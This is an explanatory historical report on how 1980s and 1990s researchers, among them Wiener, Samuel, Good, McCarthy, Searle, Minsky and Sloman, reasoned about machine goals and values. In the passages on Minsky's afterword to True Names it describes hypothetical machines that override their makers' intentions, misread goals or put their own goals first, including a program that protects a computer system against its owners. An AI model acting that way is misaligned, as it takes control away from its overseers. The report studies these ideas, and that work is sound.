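# How AI researchers reasoned about machine values in the 1980s and 1990s

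## Who discussed machine values in the 1980s and 1990s, and what did they start from?

In the 1980s and 1990s, AI researchers, philosophers, lawyers, theologians and futurists argued about what goals intelligent machines would have. They asked whether a programmer could make a machine moral, whether a machine could hold rights, and whether machines should one day replace humanity. These arguments centred on what this report calls "machine values", meaning whatever in a machine ranks outcomes or actions and so determines its goals. In a chess program, this is the formula that scores positions, and in a household robot it might be a list of tasks and prohibitions.

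No research field was devoted to machine values in the 1980s and 1990s. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, or what is good, became a field under that name only in the 2010s. Before then, each author wrote for an existing audience, usually one concerned mainly with other subjects.

### The groups and where they published

AI researchers worked mostly at a few laboratories, including those at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Edinburgh. They presented technical results at IJCAI, an international conference held every two years from 1969, and from 1980 also at the conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The association published *AI Magazine*, which included essays. Historians usually trace the phrase "machine ethics" to a 1987 article in the magazine by the science writer Mitchell Waldrop.

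Less formal discussion took place by email. Kenneth Laws, a researcher at SRI International in California, started the AIList digest in April 1983 with about 168 subscribers and an unknown number of other readers on bulletin boards. In his opening message (Laws 1983, *AIList Digest V1 #1*), he welcomed anything from tutorials to "rampant speculation", but suggested that "robotic mythology" might be better suited to SF-LOVERS, the science fiction list. He did not enforce this strictly, and within three weeks the digest carried an excerpt from a newspaper interview about AI with the novelist Stanislaw Lem.

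The same first issue gives a rough picture of what the field worked on. Alan Bundy of Edinburgh had counted the 551 papers submitted to IJCAI that year by subfield, using twelve named subfields that ranged from vision to theorem proving. None of the twelve concerned ethics or the social effects of AI, and three papers were listed as "miscellaneous". This is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because a technical conference sorts papers by technique, and a researcher with views on machine morality would have published them elsewhere.

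Philosophers and cognitive scientists mostly asked the prior question of whether a program could have beliefs or desires at all. Much of that dispute appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which printed long articles with many short replies, and from 1991 in *Minds and Machines*. Lawyers wrote about liability and legal personhood in American law reviews, and theologians published in journals of religion and science such as *Zygon*.

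Artificial-life researchers formed a group after Christopher Langton organised a workshop at Los Alamos in 1987. They studied lifelike behaviour in software, often by letting programs copy themselves, vary and compete, so that selection could produce a program's apparent goals without anyone specifying them.

The transhumanists, who favoured using technology to exceed human biological limits, were the smallest group and the most interested in minds greater than human. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the transhumanist magazine *Extropy* in 1988. The Extropians mailing list followed in 1991, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI as a catastrophic risk. Muehlhauser credits the list with hundreds of discussions whose ideas the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed in public.

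A few people crossed these boundaries. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote an afterword to *True Names*, a novella by the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon, wrote *Mind Children* (1988), in which he treated intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and heirs.

### What an AI program was

Most of these writers had in mind a kind of machine quite unlike the trained neural networks of the 2020s. The typical AI program of 1983 used rules written by a person to manipulate symbols, which are expressions that stand for things and facts.

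Expert systems were the commercial success of the day. To build one, a programmer interviewed a human specialist and wrote down what the specialist knew as several hundred "if–then" rules, which anyone could print out and read. The standard example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise on blood infections. One of its rules was roughly that if the infection is of a certain type, the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the likely point of entry is the gut, then there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that a particular bacterium is responsible. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, started from the question it had to answer, searched for rules with relevant conclusions, and checked their conditions one by one, prompting the doctor for any missing facts.

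Other programs had explicit goals. The General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw, compared means with ends, broke a problem into subproblems and worked on those first. Planning programs of the 1970s and 1980s took a goal as a logical formula, such as "block A is on block B", and searched for a sequence of actions that would make it true. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) had written for readers of *Fortune* that a researcher had to tell the machine both what to do and how, in minute detail.

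In a machine like this, values look like something a programmer types in, whether in the goal formula, the numbers that score a chess position, or the rules taken from the specialist. If the machine behaves badly, someone finds the line responsible and changes it. The machine's goals then depend on what its programmer chooses. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later wrote in an essay for Edge that AI had followed operations research, statistics and economics in treating the utility function, the formula that scores outcomes, as supplied from outside. Researchers worked on maximising it, and if the result was foolish they blamed the function rather than the system.

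Learning was a minority interest. Of the papers submitted to IJCAI in 1983, 87 were on expert systems and 49, about 9%, were on learning and knowledge acquisition. The best-known learning program was by then more than twenty years old. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers better than he did. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that this took only 8 or 10 hours of machine time. Samuel gave the program the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that might matter in a position, but not how much each feature mattered or even whether it was good or bad. The program worked that out by playing. So even here the programmer supplied the final goal, and the machine learned how to judge its progress.

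Neural networks, whose behaviour comes from adjusting their connections to fit examples, became popular again after 1986, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, grew through the 1990s. Researchers writing in 1998 therefore did not always assume the same kind of machine as those writing in 1983.

### What the debaters inherited

Every group could assume its readers knew Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he first stated in full in a 1942 short story, "Runaround". Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders, except where obedience would break the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence, so long as this conflicts with neither of the others. Asimov wrote the laws as a plot device, and his plots generally depend on the laws going wrong.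 In "Runaround", a robot circles a pool of selenium indefinitely because its drive to follow a casually worded order exactly balances its drive to avoid the danger there. Some engineers later tried to turn the laws into working software.

The most important technical exchange took place in the journal *Science* in 1960. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, opened it with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He disputed the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put in, and that people can therefore always step in and correct it. He pointed to learning machines such as a checkers program that had adjusted its own scoring. It could beat the man who wrote it, and he no longer understood many of the steps it took to choose a move. Wiener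 argued that people might well work out those steps eventually, but that machines act so fast that the damage could be done by then.

Wiener then considered the purposes people give machines. Suppose an army trains a machine on war games because no one can give it enough experience of real nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival. He also described a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation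 of it".

Samuel, whose checkers player was the kind of program Wiener had in mind, replied that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. The "intentions" it seems to show are either those of its programmer or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer laid down. To think otherwise, he argued, was to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion too. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the passages.

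Samuel and Wiener were partly arguing about different things. Samuel's claim was about where a machine's intentions come from, while Wiener's was about whether the instructions match what the person who gave them wanted. Both claims can be true, as in the bottle factory example, where every instruction came from the owner and the owner still went bankrupt. Samuel's reply seriously weakens only a cruder worry, that machines might spontaneously develop a will of their own. Wiener's argument about purposes didn't depend on that worry, though he also predicted, by analogy with clever slaves, that full intelligence and full obedience would not go together.

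Samuel maintained for two decades that intelligent machines were not a danger. Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that the field was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he told Burck that programs would one day modify their own rules and design more powerful machines, but only once people had shown them how, which would require people to understand still more. He made one exception, for a machine as complex as the brain, but thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified". This was fair for the programs of 1981, since an expert system did little that its programmers had not specified, but it did not address Wiener's concern about what would happen if machines learned and acted faster than anyone could follow.

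Later researchers also started from the work of I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1959 Good wrote that a good enough machine could be used to design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He wrote that this would lead to utopia or to human extermination depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Muehlhauser quotes the passage as the first statement of the idea. Good did not suggest there that such an aim might be hard to state or to install.

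Six years later, in his better-known paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The step from designing a better machine to an explosion is weak, since each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, a possibility Good did not examine. He was hopeful on balance and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though he admitted it was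 uncertain whether its value would be positive or negative. He also asked in passing whether a machine could feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle one that had become obsolete.

Unlike most AI researchers of the early 1980s, Good expected this machine to consist largely of artificial neural circuitry and to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, so teaching it would be like bringing up a child. So the idea that values might be trained into a machine existed well before the expert-system years, though most of the field worked on other things for a time.

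At MIT in the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's typed statements back into questions. It disturbed him that some psychiatrists saw in it the beginnings of automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that computers might come to make judicial or psychiatric decisions, and that some of those decisions might even be correct, but he held that people should still not hand such decisions to machines. He distinguished deciding, which is a matter of calculation, from choosing, which takes judgment that people acquire by living as humans among other humans. A machine, he argued, would reach its verdict on grounds that no person should accept. Finding the right purpose to put into the machine would resolve Wiener's worry but not Weizenbaum's objection, whose force depends on whether the grounds of a decision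 matter apart from how well it turns out.

### Later terms, and what counts as an anticipation

Readers today have terms for discussing machine values that writers in the 1980s and 1990s lacked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a textbook, defines AI alignment as the problem of building machines that faithfully try to do what people want, or what people ought to want. In the Stanford lecture *Value Alignment*, Hu (2026) distinguishes more finely between what users intend, what they prefer, what would be in their interest and what is morally right, and a machine could satisfy one of these while failing another.

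Goal misspecification is a gap between the goal a machine is given and what its makers wanted, as in the bottle factory. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also describes a failure of generalisation, in which the makers specify the right goal but the system learns to pursue something else. This second failure requires a machine that learns its goals. Someone picturing a planner with its goal typed in as a formula would have been unlikely to think of it, which is one reason to expect gaps in the older literature.

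An instrumental subgoal is something a machine pursues only because it helps with its final goal. Bostrom argued in 2014 that some subgoals, such as gaining resources, would be useful for many different final goals and in many different situations. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* lists this as the instrumental convergence thesis. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The opposing view, moral convergence, holds that sufficiently intelligent minds will arrive at the same, correct values.

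The names for the whole problem also came late. According to the Alignment Forum's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky coined "Friendly AI" for an AI that produces good outcomes. In 2001 Yudkowsky sent the Extropians a draft of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* for comment. The finished version, published that year, describes the design of a mind that would act benevolently.

"Value alignment" appeared a year later in the title of a paper by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter, "User-Agent Value Alignment", listed in the contents of AAAI's symposium volume *Safe Learning Agents*. Few people noticed the paper, which had 18 citations according to the discussion thread *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?* According to the same thread, the current term comes from a November 2014 essay by Russell and was widely used only from 2018. It is less certain who chose the word. Rob Bensinger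 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, recalls in the discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined?* that Russell suggested it to the institute in 2014. Another participant in that discussion asked Russell in person, and Russell said he had not coined it.

Recent terms are easy to read into older works. Muehlhauser lists Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", in which robots smother humanity with protection, under "fragility and complexity of human values", and finds a "treacherous turn" in a 1977 novel about a computer worm. Both labels were coined decades after the works they describe. They help readers find the texts, but a similar plot does not show that Williamson held the later theory or had reasons for it.

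Here, a text counts as anticipating a later idea only if it has a date and reaches the same conclusion from the same premises. A similar phrase or scene is not enough. Wiener's article anticipates goal misspecification. He starts from a machine that pursues the goal it has, faster than people can intervene, and concludes that a goal that only resembles the one people really want can bring disaster. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" sound like instrumental subgoals and derive from a main goal in much the same way, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that they give no cause for alarm. Good's 1959 remark anticipates the claim that the aims of self-improving machines could decide humanity's fate, but not the claim that those aims are hard to specify.

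Showing that one writer influenced another requires separate evidence, such as a citation, a letter or a recollection. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, credits Wiener with first raising the concern. This shows that alignment researchers honour him now, but not whether anyone was reading him in 1985. It is harder to tell whether the Shapiro and Shachter paper influenced Russell, because it shares both a phrase and a problem with the essay he wrote twelve years later. The contributor who found the paper for *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?* thought it plausible that Russell had taken the phrase from it, and equally plausible that he had not.

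## Could a machine have goals and values of its own?

In his 1960 reply to Wiener, Samuel denied that a machine could have intentions of its own, because whatever it appeared to intend came from its programmer. By 1980 the argument had split into two. Some people doubted that a machine could want anything in the sense that a person does. Others were willing to speak of a machine's goals but held that those goals really belonged to its programmer.

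### When it makes sense to say that a machine wants something

John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", gave the most permissive answer. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979), he argued that it is legitimate to say a machine believes or wants something when the statement conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered such statements useful when they help someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

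McCarthy's example was a household thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting and on when it is a degree below. He ascribed three beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. These beliefs did not extend to other subjects, such as the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo. He admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he defended the practice partly to be provocative.

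McCarthy used a fault in his home heating to show why it can be useful to describe machines as having beliefs and goals. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water temperature. He concluded that neither was mistaken, and that the downstairs controller was trying to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck. He argued that even someone with a complete program listing may need such descriptions, because a machine's current state is usually hidden and a full simulation might run a billion times too slowly.

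He also wanted rules for telling a good description from a fanciful one. He wrote B(s, p) for the statement that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. He thought a general definition of B was impossible, so he proposed a test for candidate definitions, β(W, M, B), which is true when B gives a good account of the beliefs of machine M in world W. In a good account, the beliefs are fairly consistent and change sensibly with new observations, and the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. The machine should believe whatever it asserts, unless the account gives it a goal that involves lying. The account should also include only as many beliefs as are needed to explain the behaviour, which for a stone is none.

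McCarthy expected that two very different accounts would rarely both fit a machine, just as two solutions rarely fit the same long cryptogram. Goals are a harder case than he allowed. A thermostat would behave the same way whether its goal was a warm room or a certain sensor reading. A machine that could move its own sensor would show which goal it had by either heating the room or carrying the sensor to a fire.

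McCarthy treated what a machine wants separately from how it thinks. He believed that problems largely dictate the mental structure needed to solve them, so a Martian or a machine would need a structure similar to ours. But he thought human motives had "many accidental features" that Martians might lack and that programmers would have little reason to copy. In his view, intelligent behaviour did not require love or hate, and he later advised against giving robots humanlike emotions. He added that a machine might have arbitrarily great problem-solving ability without any beliefs about harming others. This comes close to the orthogonality thesis, although McCarthy expressly left out his arguments for the claim about motives.

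The philosopher Daniel Dennett had published a similar view in "Intentional Systems" (1971), which describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, an observer works from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes the machine works as designed and follows the steps of its program. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational player with goals and information, and predicts the move that would best serve those goals. Only the intentional stance is practical against a good program, even for the people who wrote it. Dennett later argued that there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than being reliably predictable in this way.

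McCarthy agreed with the general approach but thought Dennett attributed too many beliefs to chess programs. In McCarthy's view, they had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. Yet one of Dennett's best examples is of a general belief. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he recalled a programmer's complaint that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The description was accurate enough to help an opponent, although no line of the program stated this policy. The habit came from many parts working together. A machine could therefore have a dependable preference that nobody had written into it, which casts doubt on the assumption that a programmer can always find the line responsible for bad behaviour and change it.

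### Searle's objection

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, thought this approach confused a convenient way of speaking with a fact about machines. When people say an automatic door "knows" when to open, they mean only that someone built it to serve a human purpose. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints Searle's account of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy named the same three beliefs, and Searle professed to admire McCarthy's courage.

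In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person replies by matching the shapes of the characters against the rulebook and copying out other characters. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because a computer also manipulates symbols by their shape. The same reasoning applies to goals. On this view, a program that prints "I want to win" and then wins has no desire to win, and the desire belongs to the people who wrote the program or who interpret what it prints.

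Two replies became standard. According to the systems reply, the person is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the person memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, there would be no larger system, and the person would still not understand Chinese. According to the robot reply, a computer with cameras and limbs would connect its symbols to the things they stand for. Searle answered that a camera would only send more symbols into the room.

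Searle's Chinese room argument relies on the intuition that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and people who don't share that intuition have little reason to accept it. Searle agreed that a machine could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine, but he denied that a program alone could make one think, whatever hardware it ran on. He and McCarthy were also closer on thermostats than the anecdote suggests. McCarthy had written that a thermostat need not understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of that phrase belongs to our language and not to the thermostat. They disagreed over whether something can have a belief without understanding it.

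### "A computer only does what it is told"

The more common objection was that even if a machine has goals, they are not its own, because it does only what its programmer told it to do.

Marvin Minsky thought this confused older ways of programming with what computers could do. *Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982) began with what he called "do now" programming, in languages such as BASIC, where the programmer has to imagine every step from one moment to the next. The programmer of the General Problem Solver instead wrote rules of the form "if the difference between what you have and what you want is of kind D, try method M", and the program applied a rule whenever it fitted. The programmer did not need to know when that would happen or which method would succeed, and so could write a program to solve a problem that he couldn't solve himself.

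The program used advice about which situations were better than others to move towards the better ones, instead of trying things at random. This was like climbing a hill in the dark by always stepping upwards. Minsky admitted that the method had a serious flaw, since the climber can get stuck on a small peak. He expected later programs to remember their past and look for methods that had worked on similar problems. Their programmers would then know very little about what situations the programs would meet or what they would remember, and he thought it would make "no sense at all" to say that such a program did only what it was told.

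He also disagreed with people who accepted that machines could solve problems but denied that they could choose them. He argued that solving any hard problem means breaking it into easier ones, so a program that solves hard problems must already be able to invent problems.

These are good arguments that programs choose methods and subgoals their makers did not foresee. They don't show that programs choose their final goals, and Samuel had already allowed for "subsidiary intentions" derived from the programmer's. The objection's weakness is that people do not choose their first desires either. Those desires come from heredity and upbringing, yet nobody concludes that a child's hunger belongs to its parents. If a desire can be a person's own whatever its source, a programmer's having supplied a machine's goal does not settle whose goal it is.

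### Goals without a self

Minsky built a theory of the human mind on the same idea of reducing differences. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he said that a system has a goal only if it contains a description of the situation it is to bring about, and parts that become active when the actual situation differs from that description and act to reduce the difference. He called such a system a difference-engine. A ball rolling downhill has no goal in this sense, although to an observer it may seem to be trying to get around obstacles. A child's urge to build a tower is a difference-engine. If somebody knocks the tower down, the difference reappears and the child starts building again.

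Minsky thought a mind consists of a great many such processes, which he called agents, each too simple to count as intelligent. In his view, no central self does the wanting. A child playing with blocks has an agent for building and another for wrecking, both under an agent for play. If these two conflict for long, the play agent weakens against its own rivals, and the child leaves to eat or sleep. Agents can also exploit one another. Minsky described keeping himself awake to work on a problem by imagining that a rival professor was about to solve it. His wish to work could not suppress sleepiness directly, but it could stir up anger, which kept him awake.

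In his 1982 essay, Minsky rejected what he called the "Single Agent" theory, the belief that a little person deep inside us does the seeing, understanding and deciding. He argued that this explains nothing, because the little person would then need explaining too. He nevertheless accepted that all principles of law, work and morality rest on the theory, and he advised against changing it for social purposes because that would be too risky.

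If Minsky was right, anyone who requires a machine to have goals "of its own" is requiring an owner that people also lack. His theory was only a sketch, though, and he gave little evidence that the brain contains the agents he described. The argument against a little person inside the head is sound even without those agents. But a mind may still have one well-organised system for settling conflicts between goals, which would be a self of a more ordinary kind.

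### Why a robot would need many motives

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who had taken up AI at the University of Sussex, asked how such conflicts could be settled in a working machine. In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) argued that we must understand motives and the processes they start before we can understand emotions. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) restated and extended the argument in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*. It goes roughly as follows.

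People have several independent sources of motives, and no single top goal explains them all. They also have limited resources, so they cannot think through many plans or be in two places at once. Their knowledge is incomplete, and some events happen too fast for careful thought. A robot in the same position therefore needs "motive generators", which produce new motives when something happens, and "motive comparators", which choose among them. Because a new motive may be urgent, it must be able to interrupt what the robot is doing. But a robot that stopped for every new motive would never finish anything, so it also needs some way to prevent most of them from interrupting it.

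Sloman's 1987 paper, "Motives Mechanisms Emotions", described a filter for a robot's motives. Each motive gets a quick, rough score for importance and urgency, which he called its insistence. Only motives above a threshold get the robot's attention, and the threshold rises when the robot is busy with something that matters. The filter has to work before the robot has thought about the motive, so it will make mistakes. Sometimes a motive will keep interrupting other thoughts even after the robot has decided not to act on it. A person in that condition might be anxious, angry or grieving. Sloman (1990), in *Emotions*, a message to an online AI forum, stressed that the capacity for such emotional states is a by-product of the machinery a designer installs for coping with many motives. He credited the central idea to earlier work by Herbert Simon.

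Beaudoin and Sloman planned to test the design on a simulated nursery. The nursemaid, an immobile machine outside the nursery, looks after robot babies through simple robot nannies that report problems and carry out orders. The babies can fall into ditches, run out of battery power or fall ill. Some hit others when crowded and need to be isolated. The infirmary works well for at most three babies, and a dead baby makes others sick if it isn't removed. Reports come in faster than the nursemaid can consider them. A report about one baby's low battery may have to wait while the nursemaid plans another baby's rescue from a ditch. If the baby in the ditch dies meanwhile, the nursemaid has to find and drop every plan that served the rescue.

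The nursemaid has to weigh how urgent each goal is. At a quarter to five, the goal of catching a five o'clock train has fifteen minutes left before it becomes worthless, while a student who loses five points for each day an essay is late faces a loss that grows gradually. Goals also differ in how much they take to achieve, and a chance to achieve two at once can raise the priority of both. Beaudoin and Sloman doubted that all these considerations could be reduced to one number. A person who values both health and good relations with friends may have no common scale for them, and so may be unable to rank every pair of goals. This is plausible for people, but an engineer might still be able to give a machine a single scale.

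The first premise is also less secure for robots than for people. Cogsweb Project's *'Noncognitive' States and Processes*, part of the foreword to an AI textbook, conceded to critics that typical AI programs had a single top goal. Even the nursemaid's many motives all serve one assigned role, keeping as many babies well as possible. Beaudoin and Sloman acknowledged that subgoals of a single goal can also interfere with one another, especially when something unexpected happens. The case for interruption and filtering therefore still holds, but the claim that the robot needs several independent values is weaker.

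The argument supports a narrower conclusion than the word "emotion" suggests, namely that a busy robot in an unpredictable world would probably be liable to states that work as some emotions do. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) placed the 1981 paper among "conflict theories", which explain emotions as disturbances that accompany interruptions and clashes between goals, and other psychologists define emotion differently. Sloman himself wrote that a system needs further machinery for monitoring itself to feel an emotion, and that the full human range, including nausea and being startled, requires a body like ours or a simulation of one.

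### Changing the ranking changes the conclusion

Jaime Carbonell's work shows how much can depend on the priority of goals alone. *Subjective Understanding* (1981) describes POLITICS, a program he built for his doctorate at Yale that interpreted news about international affairs as an American conservative or an American liberal might. The program represented each ideology as a tree that connected goals to the subgoals that served them, with further links recording which of two goals mattered more. The two trees shared many goals.

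In a simplified example of how the trees worked, the program learns that the Soviet Union has massed troops on the Czechoslovak border. It first looks for goals that the event affects, and finds that a Soviet takeover would set back the goal of containing communism. It then considers what the United States could do. Threatening force would serve containment but endanger a second goal, avoiding war. Negotiation would be safer but less likely to stop the Soviet Union. If the tree ranks containment above avoiding war, the program recommends the threat. If someone reverses only that ranking, keeping the same facts and rules of inference, the program recommends negotiation.

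Carbonell used the same method for personality. He represented an ambitious person, for example, by moving achievement and power higher in an otherwise ordinary goal tree. *The Counterplanning Process* (Carbonell, 1979) dealt with reasoners whose goals change as others oppose them, and included strategies for compromising on a goal or substituting another.

POLITICS modelled a conservative's values without holding them, and it would model the opposite values if a user loaded the other goal tree. Still, predicting its answers required knowing which goals it ranked highest, and McCarthy considered that reason enough to describe it as having goals. If its answers had been used to direct troops, the ranking would have mattered as much as if the program had sincerely held those values.

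### Dreyfus and what a machine could care about

Hubert Dreyfus, another Berkeley philosopher, asked where such rankings come from. He argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that a human situation contains endless facts, any of which might matter. People don't sort through them all, because their bodies, needs and habits already make some things stand out. A hungry person, for example, notices a bakery. People also don't start with a precise list of goals. They often learn what they needed only when they find it, as when someone falls in love and comes to need a particular person. A computer, by contrast, needs its objective spelled out beforehand. Dreyfus concluded that it has no situation in which anything could matter to it, and therefore no general way to tell what is relevant.

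Sloman rejected the claim that caring needs a body. He thought that a "pretty well disembodied intelligence" with the right internal organisation could feel excited anticipation of a deep mathematical discovery, and sorrow when the discovery failed. Sloman's reply covers emotion but not relevance, where Dreyfus had found a real weakness in the AI of his time. McCarthy acknowledged in 1979 that nobody had yet described even a naive view of the world completely enough to build it into a program.

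Dreyfus also assumed that a programmer would write down a computer's goals and the relevant facts. Language models of the 2020s instead learn from examples what matters in a situation. They follow most everyday situations well without bodies or hunger. This counts heavily against his claim that judging relevance requires a body, but it doesn't settle whether anything matters to the models themselves.

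### Does it matter whether the goals are real?

Much of this dispute has no bearing on how dangerous or useful a machine would be. Searle's argument assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If those answers controlled a missile battery, the room's lack of any real desire to hit people would not make the missiles less dangerous. Wiener's bottle factory had no desires either, and this did not make it safer.

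Wiener saw most clearly that a machine's purpose can have consequences whether or not the purpose is real. He wrote about those consequences without first settling that question. Dennett and McCarthy supplied the reasoning for this approach. A chess player facing a program has to plan as if it wants to win, whether or not it really does. McCarthy asked when it might be right to say that a machine knows a customer wants to book a trip to Boston and is able to make the booking but refuses. Whatever the answer, the trip isn't booked. In these works, however, Dennett and McCarthy applied the point to explaining and repairing programs, not to danger. Minsky, who had declined to define "understand" because he thought the word led only to confusion, did warn elsewhere about powerful goal-seeking programs.

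Dreyfus's objection is different because it predicts what machines will fail to do. If he had been right, machines would have remained unable to cope outside narrow tasks, which would have made them less useful and less dangerous. Whether a machine's goals are real also affects whether anyone could wrong it or blame it, since a being to which nothing matters has no stake in how others treat it.

For someone trying to make a machine safe, how its goals are arranged matters more than whether they are real. In Carbonell's program, anyone could read the ranking and reverse one link. Nobody could locate the preference that made the chess program bring its queen out early, so it couldn't simply be deleted. Sloman's design could fail in another way. The nursemaid could rank the babies' lives above everything else and still lose a baby because the filter scored the warning too low for her to consider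 it.

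## Why might a machine do something other than what its makers wanted?

A programmer may misspecify a machine's goal, as in Wiener's bottle factory, or the machine may reach the goal in a way that nobody would have approved. One of the fullest discussions of these possibilities from the 1980s appeared at the back of a science fiction book. Over the following years, several researchers found small examples in their own programs, mostly by accident.

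### Minsky's afterword to *True Names*

*True Names* (Vinge, 1981) is about hackers who meet in a shared virtual world. Government agents force one of them to help find the Mailman, who is secretly altering the programs that allocate the country's resources and turns out to be a program.

Bluejay Books reissued Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* in November 1984 with an afterword by Minsky. An MIT computer file dated 1 October contains a shorter version, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (Minsky, 1984). The two differ in wording and order. For example, the printed text begins its list of risks with self-deception, while the file begins with the choice of means. A third version that circulates online adds a sentence, found in neither 1984 text, stating that our goals themselves are ambiguous. The argument is much the same in all three.

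Minsky started from the fact that people constantly use things they don't understand. A driver steers a car without knowing how the engine works. Computer users had begun to work this way with icons, which show what a program is for and hide how it works. He expected programming to go the same way. People would express their intentions through words, gestures or examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He looked forward to this, since users care only about what a program does, but he thought it carried three serious risks.

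One reason was that the makers might deceive themselves about what they wanted. People often think they know what they want and just can't express it clearly enough. This assumes a single inner self whose wishes never conflict, an idea Minsky had rejected in 1982. Someone may want both a quiet life and an exciting one, and a better language for giving instructions would not settle which one a machine should provide.

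Much of the rest of the printed afterword supports this point. Minsky compared consciousness to a user at a terminal, who picks names from a menu and never sees the programs behind them. A walker turning a corner first starts to fall towards the inside of the turn, but is aware only of deciding to go that way. Minsky suggested that people have equally little insight into their own thinking and often act on motives they don't suspect. The comparison doesn't prove this, because someone could know their own wishes without knowing how their muscles work. Everyday behaviour, such as setting an early alarm and then turning it off, is better evidence.

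Minsky argued that it is also dangerous to leave any servant, program or not, much choice of method. The wider the choice, the more ways the servant can misinterpret the goal, and the master may not notice until it is too late. He cited Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. This risk would remain even if people knew exactly what they wanted, because nobody can list in advance every outcome they would object to. Unlike Wiener's point about speed, Minsky's argument also applies to slow machines if they have enough freedom and nobody is checking them.

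The ultimate risk, he said, would come from goal-achieving programs designed to make themselves more and more powerful. He thought people would be tempted to build them both for the power and to avoid the effort of working out what they themselves wanted. A person offered three wishes by a genie, he suggested, might first ask to be told what they wanted most. But with such powerful machines, it would take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for them to put their goals ahead of ours.

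This is the weakest part of the argument. Minsky did not explain what sort of accident he had in mind or why a slight one would be enough. All his examples came from fiction, including the overprotective robots of "With Folded Hands" and HAL, the spaceship computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*. A more powerful program would do more damage with a faulty goal, but it might also be better at working out what people had meant. Minsky could have replied that understanding a wish is different from acting on it, and that if people's wishes and instructions were muddled, the program would have no clear wish to find.

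He also seems to have misdescribed one of his examples. He wrote that the Mailman had motives "of its very own", but at the end of Vinge's story another hacker explains that it was only doing what its designers had built it to do, which was to protect the computer system from everyone, including the system's owners. The Mailman is therefore a better example of a machine with too much freedom in how it carries out its task than of one that acquires new motives. This matters in practice because someone who expects trouble only from machines that rebel won't look for it in a machine that is following its instructions.

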